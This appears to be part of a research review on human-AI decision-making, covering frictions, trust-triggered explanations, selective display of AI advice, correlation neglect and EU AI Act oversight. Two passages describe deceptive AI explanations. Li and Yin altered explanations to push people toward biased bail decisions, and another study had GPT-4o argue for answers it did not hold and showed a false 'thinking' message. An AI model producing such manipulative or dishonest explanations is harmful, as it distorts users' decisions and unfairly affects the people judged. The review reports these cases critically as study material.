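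total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference advice makes to someone receiving it for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having received advice on every earlier decision.

The effect of added friction can be split in the same way. Suppose that on the 200th case, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice raises accuracy by 4 points for a doctor who has never had to do so before, but by only 1 point for a doctor who has done so on all 200. The habituation effect is then −3 points, and a one-session experiment would have found an effect close to 4 points.

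Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring both parts by starting different people on the advice at different times, so that newcomers and experienced users face the same conditions on the same day. Some people would have the advice throughout, some would never have it, and some would lose it partway. In a study of a friction, the last group would be especially informative, because if they kept checking the AI's work after the friction was removed, a designer could use it for a few weeks as training and then remove it. Wang and Baiocchi test their design only on simulated data, so their results don't show whether frictions wear off.

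*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a study of fitness training, provides a loose analogy. People exercised with AI-generated videos of their future selves. The videos sustained performance for four weeks, but their advantage in the rate of improvement was shrinking after two weeks, and people reported getting used to them. A video that encourages exercise is very different from a delay that interrupts work, and people might tire of the delay sooner.

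There is no comparable evidence on whether resentment grows. Any study of it would have to count the people who leave. If 40 of 100 users rate the added friction 2 out of 5 and the other 60 rate it 4, the average is 3.2. If the 40 then stop using the system, the average rises to 4.0 even though nobody likes the friction more than before.

### What people do when they can leave

The closest thing to field evidence comes from education, where many AI tutors have "guardrails" that make them give hints instead of solutions. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Porter, 2025) describes a tutor, used in one lab session of a large programming course, with a button that turned the guardrails off. Students pressed it mainly because they needed help to solve the problem, were short of time, lacked self-control or were curious. Such a button may reduce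 reactance, but people also press it when they are in a hurry, which is when they tend to follow more wrong advice.

Students push back against guidance from AI tools. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools, using a language model to classify them. On its measure of resistance to guidance, 49.0% ignored it, 20.8% reworded their questions to get around it and 18.3% asked outright for the answer. Students also moved from exploring ideas towards extracting answers near assessments, so friction they tolerate in an ordinary week may fail just before a deadline.

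Some users turn to another chatbot. In the programming-tutor experiment, 20 of 132 students said they had done so. The rate was 23% among students whose tutor had been given the problem but answered with guiding questions, and between 9% and 15% for the other three versions. With about 30 students per version, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) includes instructors' accounts of how students used AI tutors over a semester. One instructor said, "The actual usage is much lower than I expected", because students did their weekly assignments with their own AI tools, but thought students used the tutor heavily for practice exams. This is one person's impression, and the tutor was competing with tools that were already good enough, so we can't conclude that friction drove anyone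 away.

| Study | What it recorded | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Gero | Ratings, prompts, comments | One session |
| Su and colleagues | Ratings, prompts | One session |
| Kocaballi and colleagues | Comments and observed behaviour | One session |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Choice between the model and a person | One session |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016 | Choice, repeated after feedback in one experiment | One session |
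| *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* | Self-reported use of another chatbot | One experiment |
| Porter | Choice to switch guardrails off | One lab session |
| *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* | Reactions to guidance in real conversations | Ordinary and assessment periods |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Instructors' impressions of use | One semester |

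No published deployment study appears to have added friction for some regular users but not others, then compared how many in each group were still using the system weeks later. The claim that friction drives people away is therefore plausible but untested, and there is no measured figure for how many would leave. A company with a widely used chatbot could run this test using its own logs, but it would also have to ask people what else they were using, because a student who switches to a rival without guardrails looks the same in the logs as one who no longer needs help.

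## Interventions that appear only when trust is too high or too low

Users may tolerate friction better if it appears rarely and only when they need it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people after every decision how much they trusted an AI. When trust was very high, the researchers gave people reasons to doubt the AI's next answer, and when it was low, reasons to believe it. People made better decisions at those moments, and showing the reasons all the time seemed to work less well. But the method depends on detecting the right moments, and the experimenters had information for this that a real system usually lacks.

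### The three settings

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and that rating determined what they saw on the next problem.

| Setting | People per group | Accuracy alone | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
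| Science questions, calibrated AI | 30 graduates | 67% | 71% |
| Science questions, overconfident AI | 30 graduates | 67% | 64% |
| Diagnosis from written symptoms, calibrated AI | 20 doctors | 74% | About 72% by design |

The researchers simulated both AIs. The calibrated AI was right about 80% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, while the overconfident AI was right less often than its stated confidence implied. The science questions had two options and the diagnoses had four.

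Before testing any intervention, Srinivasan and Thomason checked that trust affected reliance. They looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then recruited new groups. Some people saw no extra material, some saw it whenever they disagreed with the AI, and some saw it only when their trust crossed a threshold:

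- Below 5, they saw three or four sentences arguing for the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.
- Above 8, they saw one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong.

### Better decisions at the extremes of trust

The table compares the groups that saw trust-triggered interventions with the groups that saw no extra material. It covers only disagreements at moments of low or high trust, and each range spans the three settings.

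| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

These figures are probably percentage points. If the AI is right in half of the disagreements on a two-option question, lowering the sum of the two error rates by 38 points raises accuracy by 19, which matches the largest gain from supporting explanations.

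On that reading, supporting explanations raised over-reliance by at least 4 points in one setting, because under-reliance fell by at least 13 points there but the sum of the two fell by only 9. Counter-explanations reduced both kinds of error in at least one setting. A weak objection may reassure people that an answer is right. For instance, when the AI correctly said that water dissolves salts because of its strong polarity, the counter-explanation was only that low pH might help with certain salts.

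Showing explanations constantly worked less well than showing them only when trust was too high or too low. Supporting explanations shown at every disagreement lowered the doctors' accuracy, and constant counter-explanations made high-trust users of the overconfident AI less accurate than users who saw none. The researchers suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped taking them seriously. However, they tested the trust-triggered groups for statistical significance only against the groups with no extra material, so the advantage over constant use is less certain.

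The large gains also apply to a small share of the questions. If people's errors were unrelated to the overconfident AI's errors, they would have disagreed with it on about 45% of questions. If trust was low in a fifth of those cases, a 19-point gain there would raise accuracy over all questions by less than 2 points.

Comparing only low-trust moments can bias the results, because an explanation that restores some people's trust removes them from the low-trust group. Those who remain may then differ from the low-trust people who saw no explanations. Comparing all disagreements avoids most of this problem, and the benefits in that comparison were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

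Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays on the science questions with the calibrated AI. A 10-second pause after the advice, imposed only when trust was high, reduced over-reliance and under-reliance combined and improved accuracy. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment can't show whether a selective pause works better than a constant one.

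The researchers did not publish decision times for each group. If the 15-second wait appeared on a fifth of decisions, it would add an average of three seconds per decision. Everyone also spent time answering first, and the trust trigger did not reduce that time.

In a final test, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. At moments of extreme trust, those who got trust-triggered explanations were right in 67.8% of disagreements, compared with 58.4% for those who got none. The software asked the model each question ten times and drew counter-explanations from the model's own reasoning, so it could show one only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. A counter-explanation was therefore also a sign that the model was unsure, which may account for some of the benefit.

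### Why fewer interruptions can cost less

An interruption takes time whether the advice is right or wrong, so showing it on only 30% of decisions avoids most of the added time. It also gives users fewer occasions to doubt correct advice needlessly. If the trigger works, the remaining interruptions come when there are more errors to prevent. Among the doctors, a warning could prevent at most 26 acceptances per 100 wrong diagnoses when trust was high, but at most 8 when it was lower.

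In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 75% of the time and users' trust is high on 30 of 100 decisions. When the AI is wrong, showing users counter-evidence raises their accuracy by 20 points if their trust is high and by 5 points otherwise. It lowers their accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right, whatever their level of trust.

| When the counter-evidence appears | Interruptions per 100 decisions | Change in correct decisions |
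|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | −0.6 |
| On a random 30 | 30 | −0.2 |
| On the 30 high-trust decisions | 30 | +0.6 |

Triggering interventions at random saves just as much time but still makes decisions worse. Using interventions selectively improves accuracy only if the trigger predicts over-reliance or under-reliance.

High trust does not always predict over-reliance. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, counter-evidence would do more harm than good even at high-trust moments (0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 4 = −1.6 points). Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. A trust rating can identify someone likely to follow any advice, but identifying doubtful advice requires a case-specific signal, like the traffic lights shown to doctors.

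People might also resent occasional interruptions less, but the study did not measure willingness to use the system.

### Showing advice only when it should help

Noti and Chen tested how much the quality of the trigger matters. In one group of their bail experiment, participants made a first estimate, and a program then decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. The researchers had trained the program on 6,250 earlier estimates to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the actual outcome than the person.

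The table gives a score of 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The second column shows how often each rule correctly showed or hid the advice.

| When people saw the advice | Rule was right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| At random times | 58.4% | 0.755 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the trained program chose | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer than the person's estimate | 100% | 0.825 |

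People did significantly better when the trained program showed advice on only 37% of cases than when they always saw it. They did worse than with constant advice when the timing was random. A straight line between the random and trained results suggests that a selective rule had to be correct roughly two-thirds of the time to beat constant advice. This estimate covers only one task and is rough, partly because people follow scarce advice more readily.

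The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly higher than people with the trained program. On a second measure, 1 minus the absolute error, those people scored 0.622 and the algorithm scored about 0.60. But that measure rewards overconfidence, because someone who thinks a risk is 30% gets the best average score by answering 0%.

The trained program also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high-risk. With the program, people wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high-risk, compared with 38.0% when they always saw the advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 41.8%. Per 100 defendants, that is about ten fewer false alarms and three more misses, so a court that considered a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer always showing the advice.

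### Choosing the form of help

Designers can also vary the kind of help. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two exercise plans suited a fictional person. A program chose whether to give participants no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request.

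The program used data from 142 earlier participants to learn which kind of help had led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. Each situation was a combination of the question's topic, the person's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge and whether the AI was right.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were significantly more accurate with this program than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second experiment, it also beat constant explanations and a random mix of help. People with a high need for cognition scored 75% with the program in the first experiment, compared with 59% unaided and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, it was people with a low need for cognition who beat the AI, by 77% to 73%.

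The researchers told the program whether the AI was right, an advantage no real system would have. It learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong and to show a recommendation or explanation when the AI was right. A news article from Harvard's engineering school says the system takes account of the AI's confidence, which is much easier to obtain than whether the AI is right. The experiments show what a nearly perfect trigger could achieve, but a real one would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

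Accuracy could have been higher even with perfect knowledge of the AI's errors. In the first experiment, people would have scored about 88% if they had accepted every right recommendation and answered 59% of the remaining questions correctly on their own. Hiding wrong advice prevents over-reliance, but people can still reject right advice, and the program did not always show them a recommendation.

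The ratings show no sign that people became less willing to use the system. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition trusted the accuracy-focused program significantly more than constant recommendations. In the second experiment, trust did not differ significantly.

### Measuring trust outside an experiment

Few professionals would rate their trust after every decision. Asking for this rating had little effect on behaviour in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, where over-reliance was 34.8% with the question and 37.2% without it, but in a clinic it would be another interruption.

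The researchers tried to estimate trust from each session's history, such as the AI's recent accuracy. None of their five methods scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the alarms were false and half the real cases were missed. The methods also needed the correct answer after each decision, which doctors may not learn for weeks, if ever.

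More detailed behavioural data might work better. *Authorship Drift* (2026) suggests inferring trust from typing delays, pauses in editing or eye movements, but the study relied on ratings. Language models can also guess a user's state from what the user writes, although according to *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), researchers still have to validate the reliability of such guesses.

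Measuring reliance directly is more promising. In the first alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliance was only weakly related to personality, so a questionnaire beforehand would not be enough. In the follow-up, they used two deliberately wrong suggestions to identify people who over-relied on the AI, and adapted the help as soon as they had done so. The over-reliers then became more accurate, and answers took no longer on average. A hospital could run the same test on old cases with known answers, since it would be unacceptable to give doctors wrong advice about patients they are treating.

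Another option is to learn which help works for each person without estimating trust. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that does this as people work. It still needs feedback on how good each person's decisions were.

### When users learn the trigger

In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, anyone who worked out the rule could have avoided every explanation and delay by reporting a trust level between 5 and 8. Participants earned 10 cents per correct answer, which gave them some reason to want the explanations, but a busy employee might prefer to skip them. Triggers based on behaviour are harder to evade, though people could still learn to pause before accepting an answer they had not checked.

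Designers can respond by choosing a trigger that people can satisfy only by thinking for themselves, as with the Engage-to-Unlock chatbot that Su and colleagues tested. A user who learns its rule and writes an argument to unlock it has done what the designer wanted, although a user could also paste an argument from another chatbot.

People can even benefit from learning what triggers an intervention. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the program showed advice only when it expected the advice to improve on the person's estimate, so the appearance of advice was a good reason to follow it. Participants adopted 73.5% of the advice that differed from their own estimate, compared with 68.3% when the timing was random. The difference is small, so most participants had probably not worked out what the timing meant.

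### Different evidence for different people

A system that gives trusting users reasons for doubt and distrustful users reasons for belief is meant to steer both groups. Li and Yin (2024) showed how easily such steering can be misused in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained a model to predict how people respond to explanations that show how much weight the AI gave each fact. They then changed the weights shown to push people towards chosen decisions, without using the AI's actual reasoning.

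Accuracy rose significantly in three of four tasks when the researchers altered explanations to encourage correct decisions. When they aimed for biased decisions instead, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, people's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three tasks. People rated the altered explanations as just as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones. An explanation can therefore improve decisions or satisfy users without being honest.

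Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust. But some of their materials were not candid. They instructed GPT-4o to argue convincingly for whichever answer the simulated AI had given, even if it did not believe that answer, and they displayed the "thinking" message when no extra reasoning was happening.

These results suggest that deception is unnecessary. The false message did not help, and the explanations in the LLaMA test, which also improved decisions, came from the model's own attempts at the question. A designer could go further by letting every user open the arguments on both sides and using trust only to decide which appears first. No participant in these experiments had that choice, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

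## Putting accuracy, time and use on one scale

An intervention can help users catch more of an AI's errors and still not be worth using, whether it appears on every decision or only when trust is high. To judge it, a designer has to compare percentage points of accuracy, seconds of work and lost users. The simplest common unit is the correct decision, but converting to it requires someone to decide how bad each kind of error is and how much a minute of the user's time is worth.

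### How bad is each error?

The break-even formula for AI accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that an error from following wrong advice does k times as much harm as an error from rejecting right advice. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, an intervention reduces total harm when

(1 − p) × gain × k > p × loss

The rule in the earlier example gains 20 points when the AI is wrong and loses 3 when it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the left side is 2k and the right side is 2.7, so the rule is worthwhile only if following wrong advice is at least 1.35 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

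In the experiments, k would have to be higher. Forcing functions in the meal-planning study gained about 19 points and lost about 5, so with an AI that is right 90% of the time, k would have to exceed 2.4. Veterinary radiologists who read the X-ray first gained about 4 points and lost about 2, so with an AI that is right 94% of the time, k would have to be nearly 8.

Even when a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, k may not be high, because a doctor can miss a disease either by accepting an AI's mistaken all-clear or by dismissing its correct warning. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If misses make up half of the errors from following wrong advice and a fifth of the errors from rejecting right advice, the average error is as bad as 5.5 false alarms in the first group and 2.8 in the second, so k is about 2 (5.5 ÷ 2.8). If misses make up the same share of both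 groups, k is 1, no matter how bad a miss is.

A designer therefore needs to know which errors an intervention prevents and which it causes. When the AI was right, the veterinary radiologists who read first seem to have made more false alarms rather than more misses, which would raise k.

### When some users leave

Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, 82% with plain AI help and 84% with the same help plus an intervention. Everyone uses the plain system, but only a share u keep using it when the intervention is added, and the rest go back to working alone. Average accuracy is then 70 + 14u percent, which is below the plain system's 82% when u is less than 12 ÷ 14, or about 86%.

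Each person who stays gains 2 points and each person who leaves loses 12, so one departure cancels the benefit to six people. The more useful the AI, the fewer people can leave before the intervention does harm overall. This limit would be about 6% of people if they scored 50% alone, and half of them if they scored 80% alone.

The effect on accuracy also depends on who leaves and where they go. People who do badly on their own lose more accuracy by giving up the AI. If those who left scored 60% alone, about 92% of users would have to stay to keep average accuracy from falling. But students who switch to a chatbot without guardrails still get plain AI help. If everyone who left did that, the intervention would never lower average accuracy, although the company that added it would lose customers.

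A company can work out the share of users who must stay before it launches an intervention, then check whether enough of them have.

### Adding a price for time

Now suppose the intervention also adds 15 seconds per decision, about what deciding first added in the alien-medicine experiments. Over 100 decisions, that adds 25 minutes for two extra correct decisions, or 12.5 minutes each. If an extra correct decision is worth less than 12.5 minutes, the intervention isn't worth having, even if every user keeps using the system.

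To include time in the adoption calculation, convert the 15 seconds into accuracy points. If one correct decision is worth 20 minutes of the user's time, 15 seconds costs 1.25 points. The intervention pays when

u × (84 − 70 − time cost) > 82 − 70

| Value of one correct decision | Time cost in accuracy points | Share of users who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 | Cannot pay |
| 20 minutes | 1.25 | 94% |
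| 1 hour | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10 hours | 0.04 | 86% |

This assumes that working alone takes as long as working with plain AI help. If the AI normally saves time, people who stop using it also lose that saving, so slightly more people have to keep using it.

The exact value placed on time matters only in a fairly narrow range of cases. When a decision is worth many hours, an extra 15 seconds is trivial, and the result depends on whether people keep using the system. When a decision is worth only a few minutes, the added time alone outweighs the intervention's benefit.

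The same calculation can include harm weights, but k doesn't apply to people who have stopped using the system, because they have no advice to follow or reject. Their errors need weights based on consequences, such as one for a miss and another for a false alarm. Harm-weighted scores then replace the accuracies in the formula.

### Withholding the advice or letting the AI decide

So far the comparison has been between AI advice with and without an intervention. A designer could also withhold the advice or let the AI decide alone. In the running example, an AI that was right more than 84% of the time would do better deciding alone than with a person checking it.

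*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options.

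The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One study in the review found both patterns using the same design on two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they can't test this with their analysis.

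Those experiments mostly predate current chatbots, but newer results are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted results may be wrong.

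Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work this way is an alternative to having a person review every answer. The comparison was exploratory, though, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Neither review compared the same people with and without an intervention, so they can't show whether an intervention would close the gap. Their results do suggest caution where the AI is stronger, because an intervention that only makes people more sceptical would widen the gap.

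A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's information better. Those in the study gave that information too little weight and overlooked that it partly duplicated their own.

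### When agreement is not confirmation

Economists call that second mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse how it affects the choice between withholding the AI's advice, using it to assist a person and automating the decision.

In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83% chance, provided that their evidence is independent. If the AI instead looks at the same scan as the doctor and always reacts to the same shadows, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who ignores the overlap will think it is 83%.

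In the model, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information it brings minus the harm from misusing that information. The person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues assume that the person knows how accurate both sources are and goes wrong only by treating them as independent. They also assume that overlap stays about the same as the AI improves. The best policy then depends on the overlap:

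- With low overlap, assist the person at first, then automate once the AI is strong enough.
- With intermediate overlap, withhold a weak AI's advice, assist when the AI improves, then automate.
- With high overlap, go straight from withholding to automating, because assistance is never the best choice.

A person who used the information perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it. The case for withholding the AI's advice therefore depends on people making a specific mistake in how they use it. Telling them which evidence the AI used might correct that mistake, but it isn't obvious how making them wait would. A design can also create overlap between the AI's analysis and the person's own, as when the chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial saw doctors' answers and repeated them in its supposedly independent analysis.

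### When undertrust protects accuracy

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds trust to the model, defined as the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. A weight of 1 means the person doesn't discount that evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues assume that the decision is yes-or-no, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the person adds the AI's weighted evidence to their own.

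Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and gets advice from an AI that shares 90% of its evidence with them, but they ignore this overlap. By the model's formulas, if they give the advice full weight, it makes them less accurate when the AI's accuracy is below about 74%. When the AI's accuracy is above about 77%, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using its advice. Using the advice is the best option only between these two limits. If the person gives the advice half weight, the lower limit falls to about 71% and the upper limit barely changes.

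Undertrust can therefore protect accuracy, because it limits the damage from counting the same evidence twice. But the benefit is tiny in this example. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% if the person gives its advice full weight, and to 75.8% at half weight. Undertrust also makes help less useful when the AI brings new information. At 50% overlap, help remains the best option until the AI is about 82% accurate if the person gives its advice full weight, but only until about 80% at half weight.

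Undertrust gave no such protection in the study's own data, which cover 2,199 answers by online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw an AI's response. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, under the model, advice can make people's answers worse only if overlap exceeds about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

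Workers scored 85.1% with GPT-4o, which scored 88.4% alone. When Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that gave GPT-4o's evidence the right weight, accuracy rose to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real workers, perhaps because the workers could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use. An intervention that lowered trust uniformly would probably have made the people using GPT-4o less accurate.

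The researchers recommend hiding an AI's advice when the AI is too weak, showing it when the AI is in the middle range, and automating the decision when the AI is stronger than that. They also suggest training AIs to supply what people lack, which would reduce the overlap between AIs and people without requiring anyone to think harder.

### Measuring one curve instead of modelling the mind

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid assumptions about how people reason. They measure V(x), the share of yes-or-no questions people answer correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of "yes" at x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide when that probability exceeds V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

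This works under two conditions. The AI's probabilities must be accurate, so that statements it rates 70% likely are true 70% of the time. People's accuracy must also depend only on x, and not on the wording of the advice or the policy that produced it. The curve is then a "sufficient statistic": the designer needs no other information about human behaviour to find the best policy. Its shape also shows how much of the AI's assessment people should see. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), they should see all of it.

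In the first stage of an experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true while seeing GPT-4o's assessment. When that assessment was uncertain, people were 62% accurate, while the AI alone would have done no better than chance, but they were less accurate than the AI when it put the probability of truth below 33% or above 69%. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. The table adds full automation for comparison and counts human time as zero when the AI decides.

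| Policy | Accuracy | Average human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI help | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide with the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide with a three-level signal | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 |
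| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |

Having people review every statement took 45 seconds per statement and was slightly less accurate than letting the AI decide. The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide, but took about 21 minutes of human time for each extra correct answer. Showing people the AI's assessment on the uncertain statements made no clear difference.

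These participants' main error was being too sure of their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. A warning about the AI's mistakes would have addressed the wrong problem. The earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so a designer can't assume every group of users makes the same error.

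The method is least reliable when human and AI evidence overlap heavily, which is the situation the other two models were designed for. Overlap was small here, and the first-stage curve predicted each policy's accuracy to within 1.6 points. The framework also does not cover designs that collect a person's answer first and then combine it with the AI's assessment. A designer could still use it to evaluate a forced wait by measuring a second curve with the wait in place. The wait would be worth considering only for cases where the second curve was higher than both the first curve and the AI's own accuracy.

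### As the AI improves

When an AI is more accurate, users have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly reject. The table shows how 1,000 cases would change under the intervention from the start of this section (a gain of 20 points, a loss of 3 points and a delay of 15 seconds).

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Minimum k | Added time per error corrected |
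|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 27 | 1.35 | 12.5 minutes |
| 95% | 10 | 28.5 | 2.85 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 | 29.7 | 14.9 | 2 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 30 | 150 | 21 hours |

This assumes that people respond to good and mediocre AIs in the same way, which may not be true. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often. That would shrink the gain, but people might also reject its correct advice less often, so the balance could move either way. Campagner et al. also found that, despite automation bias, people working with AI could outperform either alone if the two tended to make different mistakes.

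Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web access replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task. Alone, the newer model was right on 86.4% of statements. People who saw its assessment of every statement would be right on 83.0%. The best division of statements between the model and people would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of statements, down from 46% with GPT-4o. Human judgement would add 0.3 percentage points to the newer model's accuracy, compared with more than two points for GPT-4o.

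No participants worked with the newer model, so these estimates assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in areas such as radiology and bail decisions, rare errors may do so much harm that it is worth keeping people involved even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. They recommend measures that combine the expected harm from each kind of error with time and money.

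Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and following its wrong advice is 100 times as harmful as rejecting its right advice. Over 1,000 cases, the intervention in the table prevents two serious errors and causes about 30 minor ones, a net benefit equal to avoiding 170 minor errors. The intervention takes 250 minutes in total, so it is justified if avoiding one minor error is worth more than about a minute and a half.

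The argument works only if people catch the errors that matter. An average gain of 20 points could come entirely from catching obvious, harmless mistakes, while a doctor still misses a fatal drug interaction because they don't know about it either. The gain is also hard to measure when the AI is this accurate, because 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about ten AI errors. A hospital would have to test staff on old cases that the AI got wrong, and seeing so many errors might make staff check more than they normally do. If dangerous cases can be recognised in advance, it makes more sense to interrupt people only for those.

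### When the law limits the choice

The calculation may favour automation where the law requires human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and to detect problems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may follow the system's output without thinking or trust it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

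These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, toys and lifts (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*).

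For these systems, a company has to find which form of oversight works best, rather than simply choosing the more accurate of an intervention and an unsupervised AI. The automation-bias clause gives little help with this because it calls for awareness but sets no target for reducing over-reliance. General warnings are the easiest way to raise awareness, but they have mostly failed to change what people do.

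*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on providers and paying too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. The employer that deploys a recruitment tool decides how many applications each person must review per hour, and time pressure can increase over-reliance even when the provider has explained the risk well.
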